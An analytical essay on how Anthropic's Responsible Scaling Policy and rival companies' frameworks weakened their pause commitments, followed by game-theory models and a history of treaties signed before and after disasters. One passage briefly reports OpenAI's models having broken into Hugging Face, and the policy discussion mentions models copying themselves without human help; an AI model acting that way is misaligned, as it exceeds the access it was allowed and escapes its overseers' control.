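Anthropic modelled its first policy on laboratory safety rules that require stricter precautions for deadlier germs. It sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

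Each level came with its own safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release whenever it could build a model but could not yet put the required safeguards in place. Its researchers would test a model every time its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. They would design the tests to give a warning before a model reached the danger level, with a sixfold safety margin in effective compute. If a model triggered a warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and check for a false alarm. If the alarm was real, training would not resume until the safeguards were ready. The company also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

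Anthropic could use rivals' behaviour as a reason not to pause only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and it would consult governments first. Anthropic added in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models already did.

In the two-company game, this is a promise to pace no matter what the rival does, which makes sense only for a company with L above 1,500. Either Anthropic was that worried in 2023, or it expected others to keep the promise too. Its later account supports the second explanation.

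### The escape clause

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect that October with a much wider exception, again in a footnote. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI models, including its own, had become and press the US government to regulate.

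Anthropic reasoned that its own models would add little to a risk that someone else had already created. Similarly, in the two-company game, racing adds much less risk when the rival is already racing. But every developer can reason this way. If five developers each add two percentage points of risk, and each considers two points too small to matter, together they add ten points.

This version kept the promise to pause. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would first try quicker substitutes that gave the same protection. If those failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model, or delete it if the company could not keep it secure. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

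The new version also loosened other rules. The maximum gap between rounds of tests grew from three months to six, and Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin because it thought the science could not support a precise figure. Anthropic also disclosed that it had broken a few of the original rules in small ways, including these two. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed its tests to provide the promised margin.

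Two smaller changes followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand any sophisticated insiders, having already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risks ASL-3 was meant to address. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first switched on ASL-3 safeguards and had to meet it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

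### What changed in February 2026

The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no such commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter measures, including security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to them alone. In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger from its models, and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

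Anthropic retained two narrower promises to delay, which apply only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | How rivals' behaviour matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | It doesn't, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Use substitutes; if they fail, withdraw the model and pause training of similar ones | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones |
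| 3.0, February 2026 | No general duty to stop | Anthropic will delay while it has a clear lead, or to match rivals if all of them can show they have contained the risk |

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an early analysis of the new policy, for the research institute GovAI. They pointed out that the escape clause had already made the promise conditional, but Anthropic has now reversed the default. Under version 2, it started with strict safeguards and could lower them if a rival was careless. Under version 3, it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

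The default matters because companies know little about one another. If neither of two companies can tell how careful the other is, both keep their strict safeguards under version 2, but neither has to delay under version 3 because neither has strong evidence about the other. In the two-company game, a company at L = 800 would pace if it saw a 44% chance that its rival would too. "Strong evidence" about every serious competitor sounds like a much higher standard.

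Anthropic made four smaller revisions between April and July. After readers asked about the wording, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the two remaining promises don't cover. Because this describes an attitude, it would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken it. A more substantial change in April gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

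The July version also redefines the threshold at which the two remaining promises apply. A model reaches it if Anthropic could replace all its research scientists and engineers with AI at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is about twice as fast as normal, plausibly because of AI's contribution. If the speed-up that Amodei described in September is roughly a doubling, Anthropic may already be near the threshold. Whether it then had to delay anything would still depend on its rivals.

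### What Anthropic had been counting on

In an explanation published with version 3 of its policy, Anthropic said that when it wrote the first version, it recognised that it probably could not put some of the later safeguards in place alone, such as protecting models against misuse by hostile states. It made its promise anyway, hoping that by the time those safeguards were due, the world would "clearly see the dangers" and governments would help.

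According to Anthropic, that alarm did not come in time. The test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness. The safeguards had also not become easier to put in place. Anthropic cited a RAND assessment that the highest level of model security is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

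Anthropic's explanation is unusually direct evidence about whether promises to pause need shared urgency to last. Outsiders usually have to guess why a company abandoned a commitment, but Anthropic itself said that its commitment had depended on others becoming alarmed. It said this in February, before the summer's incidents could have influenced its account. But a company giving up a burdensome promise has an obvious reason to blame circumstances, and Anthropic might have offered the same explanation if it had simply not wanted to pause.

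Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put less emphasis on the lack of regulation, which he regarded as old news. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025. For him, the new version mainly corrected mistakes in the design of the old one, and the biggest mistake was giving people the impression that Anthropic would pause alone. His account weakens the idea that the promise was sound but failed for political reasons. But he too thought the case for slowing down might be different if Anthropic could rely on the rest of the industry to do the same.

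### The case for dropping the promise

Karnofsky argued that the old policy made it harder for Anthropic to assess its models honestly. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds, it would have had to stop until it met the matching security standard, which he thought could take years. This put enormous pressure on the company to conclude that its models were still below those thresholds. He did not think it had made any unreasonable judgements so far, but he had felt the pressure himself.

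The thresholds were becoming a practical problem by then. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level of an entry-level AI researcher. It admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that the decision relied on more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the model's risks rather than a pause, but the next one up was much more demanding. When evidence is this unclear, a company can easily assume the worst if that adds only a few weeks of work, but it will look much harder for reasons to doubt the evidence if the result would be a year without a new product.

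Another argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic makes this its main justification in version 3, but concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do, before any rival had forced it to choose whether to pause alone.

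Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would work as a warning. Because the evidence was so ambiguous, he expected most people to dismiss it as a false alarm, and Anthropic's competitors to find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and later use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to play down the extra risk from its own models. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment nobody would follow. Their argument is strong if Anthropic was never going to pause, which they had long suspected. Someone who thought Anthropic had a reasonable chance of pausing should find the first option more attractive than they did.

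### The case against

Critics' first complaint was that the change made Anthropic's promises harder to trust. In 2023 Anthropic had described its ASL-3 commitments as "difficult, binding constraints", and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. People who believed Anthropic then have less reason to believe its new roadmap. Rivals also have less reason to believe it, which may matter more, because a company that will pace its development only if it trusts Anthropic to do the same has now seen Anthropic rewrite its best-known promise.

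The change also weakened a possible alarm signal. People would notice if a company stopped training its best model because it thought the model too dangerous. Williams and Freund doubted that a Risk Report would have the same effect if the company used it to justify releasing a model despite an unacceptably high risk. They and Karnofsky disagree mostly about the audience. Karnofsky was probably right that few politicians or rival executives would have known what to make of a pause in February. By August, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a pause by Anthropic might have had far more influence. Keeping the old policy a few months longer would have preserved that option. Karnofsky replies that the old policy was distorting the company's work every day, and that abandoning it at the last moment would have looked much worse.

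Williams and Freund also worried that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, without copying the Risk Reports and roadmap that Anthropic had offered in return. They argued that if the real problem was that no company could act alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. Amodei's proposals for legislation later in the year partly met that objection. Anthropic could also have added some easy promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing its most capable models.

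The two researchers reacted negatively at first but ended up moderately positive, because Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place and no other developer published such structured explanations of its decisions to proceed. They thought the effect would depend on how well Anthropic carried out the new policy and how other companies responded. That seems fair, but the reports only partly replace the promise, because Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work and a reader who learns from a Risk Report that a model is dangerous has no way to make the company stop.

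### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other companies also made their safeguards depend on what their rivals did. In February 2025, four months after Anthropic widened its escape clause and a year before version 3 of its policy, Google DeepMind revised its framework to describe some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

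In April 2025, OpenAI added an escape clause that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if the change does not add meaningfully to the overall risk of severe harm, it announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. The last condition makes this clause tighter than the one in Anthropic's second version, which set no lower limit. But the clause still lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards, because developers can all lower their safeguards together if each stays slightly above the one below.

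Meta built the comparison with rivals into its thresholds. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce, but a model met that threshold only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already offered the same help, Meta's might never reach the threshold. Anthropic's 2023 footnote had ruled out this reasoning.

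These clauses weakened the promises without removing them. When METR compared the companies' frameworks in December 2025, all three still included conditions for halting development.

### The July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute found in its July 2026 AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally as models approached danger thresholds. Some had cited what competitors were doing.

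For the index, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence from before 3 June. They relied on public documents and on a survey, which five of the companies answered, according to Axios. Each expert graded every area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. The Future of Life Institute gave these grades overall and for the two areas closest to the pause promises:

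| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The phrase "weakened or voided" covers quite different changes, as the institute's advice to each company reflects. It asked Anthropic to restore its pause commitment and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding". Its main recommendations to OpenAI were on other matters, such as ending the leadership's power to overrule the company's internal safety group. It advised Meta on measurable thresholds, audits and whistleblower protection. The finding is therefore better evidence that all four companies weakened their commitments than that they did so to the same degree.

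One of the experts, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates what Anthropic did. Anthropic gave up its promise to stop, so it is free to release such a model, but it has not announced a plan to release one.

Dropping the promise did little harm to Anthropic's grades. Its overall grade stayed at C+ between the December 2025 edition and the July one, where it was the highest of the nine companies, and its framework also got the best grade. The experts may have given it enough credit for its Risk Reports to offset the lost promise, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The index is supposed to put pressure on companies by damaging the reputations of those that do badly, yet a rival reading it would see that a company can withdraw its pause promise and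 still come first.

### Competition, unclear tests or politics

Anthropic blamed unclear tests, the political climate and safeguards too demanding for one company to implement alone. The last problem is partly due to competition, because a company with no rivals could take as long as it needed.

Competition is the best-supported explanation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all explicitly cited what other developers might do when they loosened their promises, and Meta's definition has a similar effect. Anthropic's escape clause dates from 15 October 2024, three weeks before the US presidential election, so the change of administration cannot explain it. However, the companies have mostly described fear of future competition. None of the four has pointed to a case in which it was about to pause but carried on because of a careless rival.

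Unclear test results can't explain the retreat alone, because in May 2025 they led Anthropic to adopt stricter safeguards. It could not rule out that its model was dangerous, and the safeguards were a manageable burden. By February 2026, similar doubts were arising about thresholds that might require Anthropic to stop altogether. The ambiguity seems to have made the old promise harder to apply honestly and left Anthropic without the evidence it needed to alarm others.

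The political climate is the weakest of the three as a separate cause. It did remove the help Anthropic had hoped for, and a law covering every developer would have made the promise much easier to keep. But Karnofsky wanted the change mainly for other reasons, and two of the largest American states passed AI safety laws in the months before version 3. Those laws required companies to publish safety frameworks but did not require anyone to pause.

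Another part of the explanation is that nobody outside Anthropic had to agree to the change. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and no other company had given anything in exchange for the promise. Karnofsky has said that the rewrite took about a year of hard work, so changing the policy was difficult, but the difficulty was entirely internal.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause on 24 February 2026, 200 days before the heads of its main rivals publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. The timing fits the view that a company will not keep a promise made before its rivals are alarmed once doing so becomes difficult. But it does not show that Anthropic would have kept this promise if its rivals had been alarmed sooner. The rivals did not offer to restore their own pause promises when they endorsed a slowdown in September, and Amodei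 still opposed a general pause in November. Anthropic did delay its next model that autumn, but for a fixed period of at least six weeks, which is a much easier commitment to keep than a pause that lasts until the safeguards are ready.

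## Why the timing of an agreement could weaken or help it

Anthropic's promise to pause is a single case, but economists and political scientists have long argued over whether states do better to sign treaties before or after they understand a problem. They disagree partly because some focus on how easy an agreement is to sign and others on how easy it is to keep. Most of their work concerns states, often ones that pollute, so it applies only loosely to AI companies.

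### Signing before anyone knows who will lead

In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), the political scientist Oran Young asked why states manage to set up joint arrangements for some cross-border problems and not for others. He thought a "veil of uncertainty" was one thing that helped, an idea he took from Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan's work on how people agree on constitutions. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), Young explained that the veil comes from anything that makes it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect one's interests over time. The philosopher John Rawls had imagined people choosing rules without knowing their own place in society. A government behind Young's veil, however, knows which country it governs but can't tell whether a rule will help or hurt that country in ten years, so it has reason to choose a rule it could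 live with either way.

Suppose two companies are considering a rule that limits how fast either can improve its models. Under the rule, the company that ends up leading will lose 40 and the laggard will gain 60. If each company thinks it has an even chance of leading, each expects to gain 0.5 × (−40) + 0.5 × 60 = 10, so both sign.

Both companies can sign out of self-interest, as long as neither is too confident that it will lead. A company that thinks its chance of leading is p expects to gain 60 − 100p from the rule, so it signs only if p is below 60%. If both companies think they are 70% likely to lead, each expects to lose 10 and neither signs, even though they can't both be right. Executives who often tell investors that they will win may be especially prone to this overconfidence.

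### Keeping the rule once the leader is known

Now suppose one company pulls ahead. It loses 40 by following the rule, and it will leave the agreement unless it would lose more by leaving, for example through fines or lost trust. This can happen even if the danger hasn't changed since the companies signed and both signed in good faith.

Suppose instead that both companies have also become alarmed, and that the shared danger makes the rule worth 50 more to each. The leader now gains 10 by staying, so no one has to threaten it.

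| Situation | Rule's value to the leader | Rule's value to the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows who will lead | 10 expected | 10 expected |
| Leader known, no added alarm | −40 | 60 |
| Leader known, both alarmed | 10 | 110 |

The example suggests that early agreements can be easier to sign but harder to keep. Urgency helps because it changes what the leader gains from staying. The laggard's alarm helps much less, because the laggard wanted the rule anyway. Mild alarm in the leader may not be enough, since an extra 30 would still leave it losing 10 by staying.

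The extra 50 has to depend on the leader staying. If the laggard would keep following the rule alone, the leader could leave and keep some of the added safety. Another problem arises if the leader thinks it is the safest builder, as in the pace-or-race game. If it counts the added risk of letting a careless rival catch up as a loss of 20, the rule is worth −10 to it, and it leaves even if it sincerely fears AI.

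The laggard could also pay the leader to stay. With no added alarm, a payment of 50 would leave each of them 10 better off. States sometimes do this in treaties, with money or technology. But if an AI company paid a competitor not to improve its products, the payment would help the lawyers already suing over the September statements.

Young's argument is mainly about reaching agreement, and he did not assume that a signed rule would work. In *The Study of International Regimes*, Levy, Young and Zurn (1995) use the term "dead letter regimes" for arrangements whose members have explicit rules but don't expect one another to follow them. They ask separately whether an arrangement survives a change in the circumstances that produced it.

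### Models of treaties signed before and after learning

Economists have tried to test Young's idea with models of environmental treaties. In *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Kolstad (2003) contrasts that idea with the view of the economist Richard Cooper, who concluded from the long history of public health agreements that states rarely cooperate until they have resolved most of their uncertainty.

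In Kolstad's model, each country either pollutes, which earns it 1, or stops. Each polluter does damage γ to every country, itself included. Countries that join the treaty decide together, and n members stop polluting only if nγ is at least 1. The treaty is stable when it has just enough members to meet this condition, because if one left, the others would start polluting again. A stable treaty has three members when γ = 0.4 and seven when γ = 0.16.

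Suppose the two values are equally likely. If the countries never learn the value, they act on the average, 0.28, and four join. That is fewer than five, the average of three and seven, so uncertainty alone shrinks the treaty. If they learn the value after joining but before deciding whether to pollute, only three join. But if the higher value has only a 10% chance, six join when they will never learn the value, and either three or seven join when they will learn it after joining. So expecting to learn the value can shrink or enlarge a treaty. Kolstad got the same results when each country was unsure about its own position, the case in which Young's veil should have helped.

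These results matter less when there are few parties. In the model, if there are only two countries and neither would stop polluting alone, both join whenever the treaty is worth having, because it would end if either left. The model therefore gives little reason to think that uncertainty would keep the United States or China out of an agreement between the two.

Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, found that whether learning more before joining an agreement helps countries depends on what they are uncertain about. When they don't know who will benefit most from less pollution, three countries join. If they find out before deciding, at most two join, and the countries as a group end up worse off. When they don't know how large the benefit will be for everyone, three join whether or not they find out first, but finding out makes the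 group better off because nobody cuts pollution by the wrong amount. With ten or more countries and a suitable system of side payments, the first result reverses, and the group does best by learning before deciding.

Agreement is easier when the parties don't know who will gain, but it can be harder when they don't know how much is at stake. In 2023 AI developers were unsure about both. The best time to agree would be after the danger has become clear and before a leader has emerged, but with AI that moment may never come. Claude Mythos Preview alarmed governments because one company, Anthropic, had built a model with a striking new ability, which showed both that the danger was closer and that Anthropic was ahead.

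Other models differ on whether signing early is better than waiting. Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus (2018), in *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements*, report that when countries care only about their average outcome, signing before learning has mostly come out better in models of shared uncertainty about damage. (Finus and Pintassilgo's result goes the other way, which shows how sensitive these models are to the costs they assume.) When Ulph and colleagues made the countries risk-averse enough, or willing to give up enough expected gain to avoid a bad outcome, learning first was better in most of the cases they considered. They suggest that this may help explain why governments took so long to get from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris climate agreement. However, their model assumes that no damage builds up while countries wait, whereas an AI developer that waits for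 better evidence may meanwhile build the model it is worried about.

All three papers also assume that a country that joins before learning can't leave afterwards. So they can show that an early treaty would bring larger benefits if it held, but not that it would hold. Ulph and colleagues say that letting membership change would be more interesting but technically very challenging. For AI, whether members would stay is the main question, since Anthropic needed no other company's consent to drop its promise.

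### Early control and early ignorance

Another argument for acting early comes from David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). He thought that by the time people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive. People who want early rules for AI tend to cite this second problem. Amodei's reason for not seeking binding rules in 2023 was roughly the first problem, that the need for change cannot be foreseen early on.

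Collingridge's point implies that the leader loses more by following the rule as time passes. Suppose it would lose 40 this year but 60 next year, because by then it will have built more data centres and promised more to its shareholders. If it is alarmed enough to accept a loss of 50, it would stay in the agreement this year but not next year. Alarm would then have to grow faster than the industry, and if a group waits until everyone is alarmed, the same level of alarm might no longer be enough to keep the leader in the agreement.

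The veil and the dilemma both concern ignorance, but they call for different kinds of early agreement. Companies that don't know who will lead can still agree on how to share the burden of a limit. But they may limit the wrong thing if they don't know what the danger will look like, and sharing the burden fairly won't fix that.

### High compliance can mean a shallow treaty

The best-known reason to distrust a good record of compliance is that the agreement may be shallow. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, responding to a group of scholars they called the managerial school, who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. These scholars blamed most failures on vague wording, weak administrations or events outside anyone's control, and recommended technical help and openness over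 punishment.

Downs and colleagues replied with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the local orchestras. She counts mistakes at concerts, finds few, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States can similarly choose treaties that are easy to keep. The AI companies' promise to the White House to describe what their models can do was also easy to keep.

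In a model of two countries that each start with a 100% tariff, larger tariff cuts are harder to sustain because they increase what a country gains by cheating. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

This argument is weakened by the difficulty of measuring depth, which lets a critic call almost any well-kept treaty shallow. Downs and colleagues admit that their estimates of depth are crude. They also accept that some arms treaties from the end of the Cold War look deep and had little enforcement. But they doubt that these treaties are as deep as they look, because the baseline would be the behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer existed.

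In that reply, they concede that a party may keep a demanding promise without much enforcement if its interests change enough. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that changes in technology, prices, governments and ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined. Alarm about AI could be a change of this kind. But they caution that policymakers know much less about how to produce such changes than about how to punish cheating, and that the changes can be reversed. For example, they thought the agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons was weakening because the weapons had become relatively cheaper.

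Their argument implies that parties will choose an easy deal if they aren't yet alarmed and have no one to enforce it, though the argument isn't directly about timing.

### A long future makes bargaining harder

A long-lasting rule gives each side more to lose by cheating, because the other side can retaliate for years. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but points out that states first have to agree on the terms. Better terms are also worth more if they will last for years, so each side has a reason to hold out for them.

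He models the bargaining as a contest in which two states each wait for the other to accept the less attractive of two deals. In his example, the better deal is worth 1 a year more than the worse one, each state loses 5 a year without a deal, and both discount the future at 10% a year. The average wait in the slowest version of the contest is one year. By his formula, that wait would double if the states discounted the future at 5%, and halve if each lost 10 a year without a deal. Alarm should therefore shorten a stand-off if it makes having no agreement look worse.

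Young would expect lasting rules to be easier to agree on, because their effects are harder to foresee. This conflicts less with Fearon's argument than it seems to, because a state can hold out for better terms only if it knows which terms are better for it. Once developers know who is ahead, Fearon's account probably fits them better than Young's.

Fearon's condition for enforcement also shows what a change in the race does to a deal. Suppose cheating earns 2 a year until the other side notices, after which the deal collapses for good and each side loses 1 a year. With a 10% discount rate, the deal survives only if the other side would notice within the times below:

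| Deal | Longest delay in noticing |
|---|---|
| Even: each side gets 0.5 a year | 6.9 years |
| Lopsided: one side gets only 0.1 | 4.6 years |
| Lopsided, but collapse costs each side 3 a year | 9.7 years |

A deal that looked even before either side knew who would lead may become lopsided when one pulls ahead, and the disadvantaged side is then more tempted to cheat. Alarm can offset this by raising the loss the parties expect if the deal collapses. But people who think AI will soon transform the world may also care less about what happens under the deal in ten years. If they discount the future at 50% a year, the time limit for detecting cheating under the even deal falls from 6.9 years to 1.4, and raising the loss from collapse to 3 increases it only to 2.4. Alarm about a danger that seems very close could therefore help the parties sign quickly but leave them with a deal that needs much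 faster detection of cheating.

Fearon also expects that states that see no way to enforce a deal will discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague for political reasons, or not bargain at all. The declarations from the AI summits look like vague agreements of this sort. But governments that didn't care much about the danger might have signed the same texts, so the declarations alone can't show that enforcement was the obstacle.

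### What the treaty record should show

These arguments make different predictions about older agreements, some of which have had decades in which to fail.

| Argument | What the record should contain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Young's veil of uncertainty | Fair terms that states accepted before they knew who would lose | States usually agree only after they know who will lose |
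| Collingridge's dilemma | Early rules that were cheap to adopt but often aimed at the wrong danger | States restrain old industries as easily as new ones |
| Downs and colleagues on depth | Well-kept shallow treaties, and deep ones that last only with enforcement or changed interests | Deep treaties that last without either |
| Fearon on bargaining | Long stand-offs over lasting rules, which shorten when having no deal hurts more | Stand-offs that are no shorter when having no deal hurts more |
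| The leader-and-laggard example | Early deals that lose a party once it learns that it is the loser, unless leaving is costly or its alarm has grown | Losers that stay although leaving would cost them little and they are no more alarmed |

A treaty that lasts after a disaster would fit several of these rows. The party with the most to lose may have stayed because the disaster frightened it, because governments responded by adding inspectors and penalties, or both. A more informative case would be an agreement whose rules and penalties stayed the same while the parties' fear of the danger rose or fell.

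## Treaties signed before and after a disaster

The ozone agreements come closest to a clean comparison of treaties signed before and after a disaster, though even they are imperfect. Many of the same governments signed a weak text in March 1985 and a much stronger one in September 1987, with an alarming discovery in between. Older treaties can also help show whether agreements made before a disaster were shallower, or broken more often, than those made after one. The depth column below is a rough judgement of how much the signers gave up.

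| Agreement | What caused alarm | Date of text | Depth | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on gas shells | A weapon no army yet had | July 1899 | Shallow when signed | No |
| Geneva Protocol on gas and germ weapons | Gas attacks from 1915 | June 1925 | Moderate | Partly |
| Baruch Plan for atomic energy | Hiroshima, August 1945 | June 1946 | Very deep | Never agreed |
| Antarctic Treaty | Rival claims in the 1940s and 1950s | December 1959 | Fairly shallow | Yes |
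| US-Soviet hotline | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | June 1963 | Shallow | Yes |
| Partial test ban | Fallout from 1954, then the Cuban crisis | August 1963 | Moderate | Yes, among its members |
| Outer Space Treaty | Fear of bombs in orbit after 1957 | January 1967 | Fairly shallow | Yes, so far |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Fear of germ warfare in the 1960s | April 1972 | Deep | No |
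| None | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | None | None | Not applicable |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | Theory of ozone loss, 1974 | March 1985 | Shallow | Yes |
| Two conventions on nuclear accidents | Chernobyl, April 1986 | September 1986 | Shallow | Mostly |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Ozone hole, May 1985 | September 1987 | Deep | Yes |
| Action plan on nuclear safety | Fukushima, March 2011 | September 2011 | Not binding | Not applicable |
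| Pandemic Agreement | COVID-19, January 2020 | May 2025 | Fairly shallow | Too early to say |

### Four treaties that came before a disaster

At The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. No army had such a shell, so the promise seemed to require no change. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine into the Allied trenches. Germany could argue that this did not break the promise, because a cylinder is not a projectile. Both sides soon used gas, later mostly in shells, and it killed roughly 90,000 soldiers by the end of the war.

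This is the best historical case for the claim that early agreements are weak. The drafters also guessed wrong about how gas would first be delivered on a battlefield, as Collingridge's argument about early control would lead us to expect. But better wording would probably not have saved the promise, because the armies later used gas shells, which it plainly covered.

The Antarctic Treaty has held up much better. In 1959, twelve countries agreed to keep military bases and nuclear explosions out of Antarctica, set aside their territorial claims, and let one another inspect their stations. Rivalry over the continent had already led to gunfire in 1952, when Argentine troops shot over the heads of a British landing party. But no country was making money from Antarctica or needed it for defence, so the treaty has been easy to keep.

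The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from putting nuclear weapons in orbit or claiming the Moon. The United States and the Soviet Union could already hit each other with ordinary missiles, so neither gave up much by agreeing to this. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile designed to carry a warhead partway around the Earth, and American officials accepted that this did not break the rule because the warhead would not complete an orbit. The treaty may yet face a harder test, because American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied.

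The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 required its members to destroy a whole class of weapon and never make it again, but it provided no inspections. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then secretly expanded its own programme under cover of a civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

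Two of these four treaties failed, but it is hard to blame their timing alone. Unlike the Antarctic Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. A vaccine laboratory also looks much like a weapons laboratory, so the Soviet Union could expect to cheat for years without anyone proving it.

### What governments signed after a disaster

Governments banned gas again in 1925, after the First World War. The Geneva Protocol covers every way of using gas, which closed the loophole for cylinders, but many members reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. Italy broke the protocol in Ethiopia ten years later. In the Second World War, the main armies in Europe had large stocks of gas but did not use it on the battlefield, and both sides feared retaliation. The shared experience of a disaster produced a better treaty, but the threat of retaliation was probably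 a major reason these armies kept to it.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. They agreed on a direct communications link in June 1963 and on a partial test ban in August. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958 but stalled over how many inspections each side would allow. The 1963 treaty avoided that dispute by allowing underground tests and banning only those in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance.

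Both superpowers kept this promise, but both carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The crisis made the two governments readier to sign, but it did not settle their argument about inspections, so they signed only the part of the deal that did not need them.

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and Swedish workers detected the fallout two days later, before Moscow had admitted to an accident. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions. One requires a country to give early notice of an accident that could send dangerous radiation across its borders, and the other sets out how countries will help one another. The Soviet Union was already a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the drafters could build on voluntary guidelines that the agency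 had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

Neither convention made reactors safer, and governments did not adopt a binding convention on reactor safety until 1994. It relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. The duty to notify has also rarely been seriously tested. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied responsibility, but the levels were low enough that it may not have been required to warn anyone.

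### Alarm that did not produce a binding treaty

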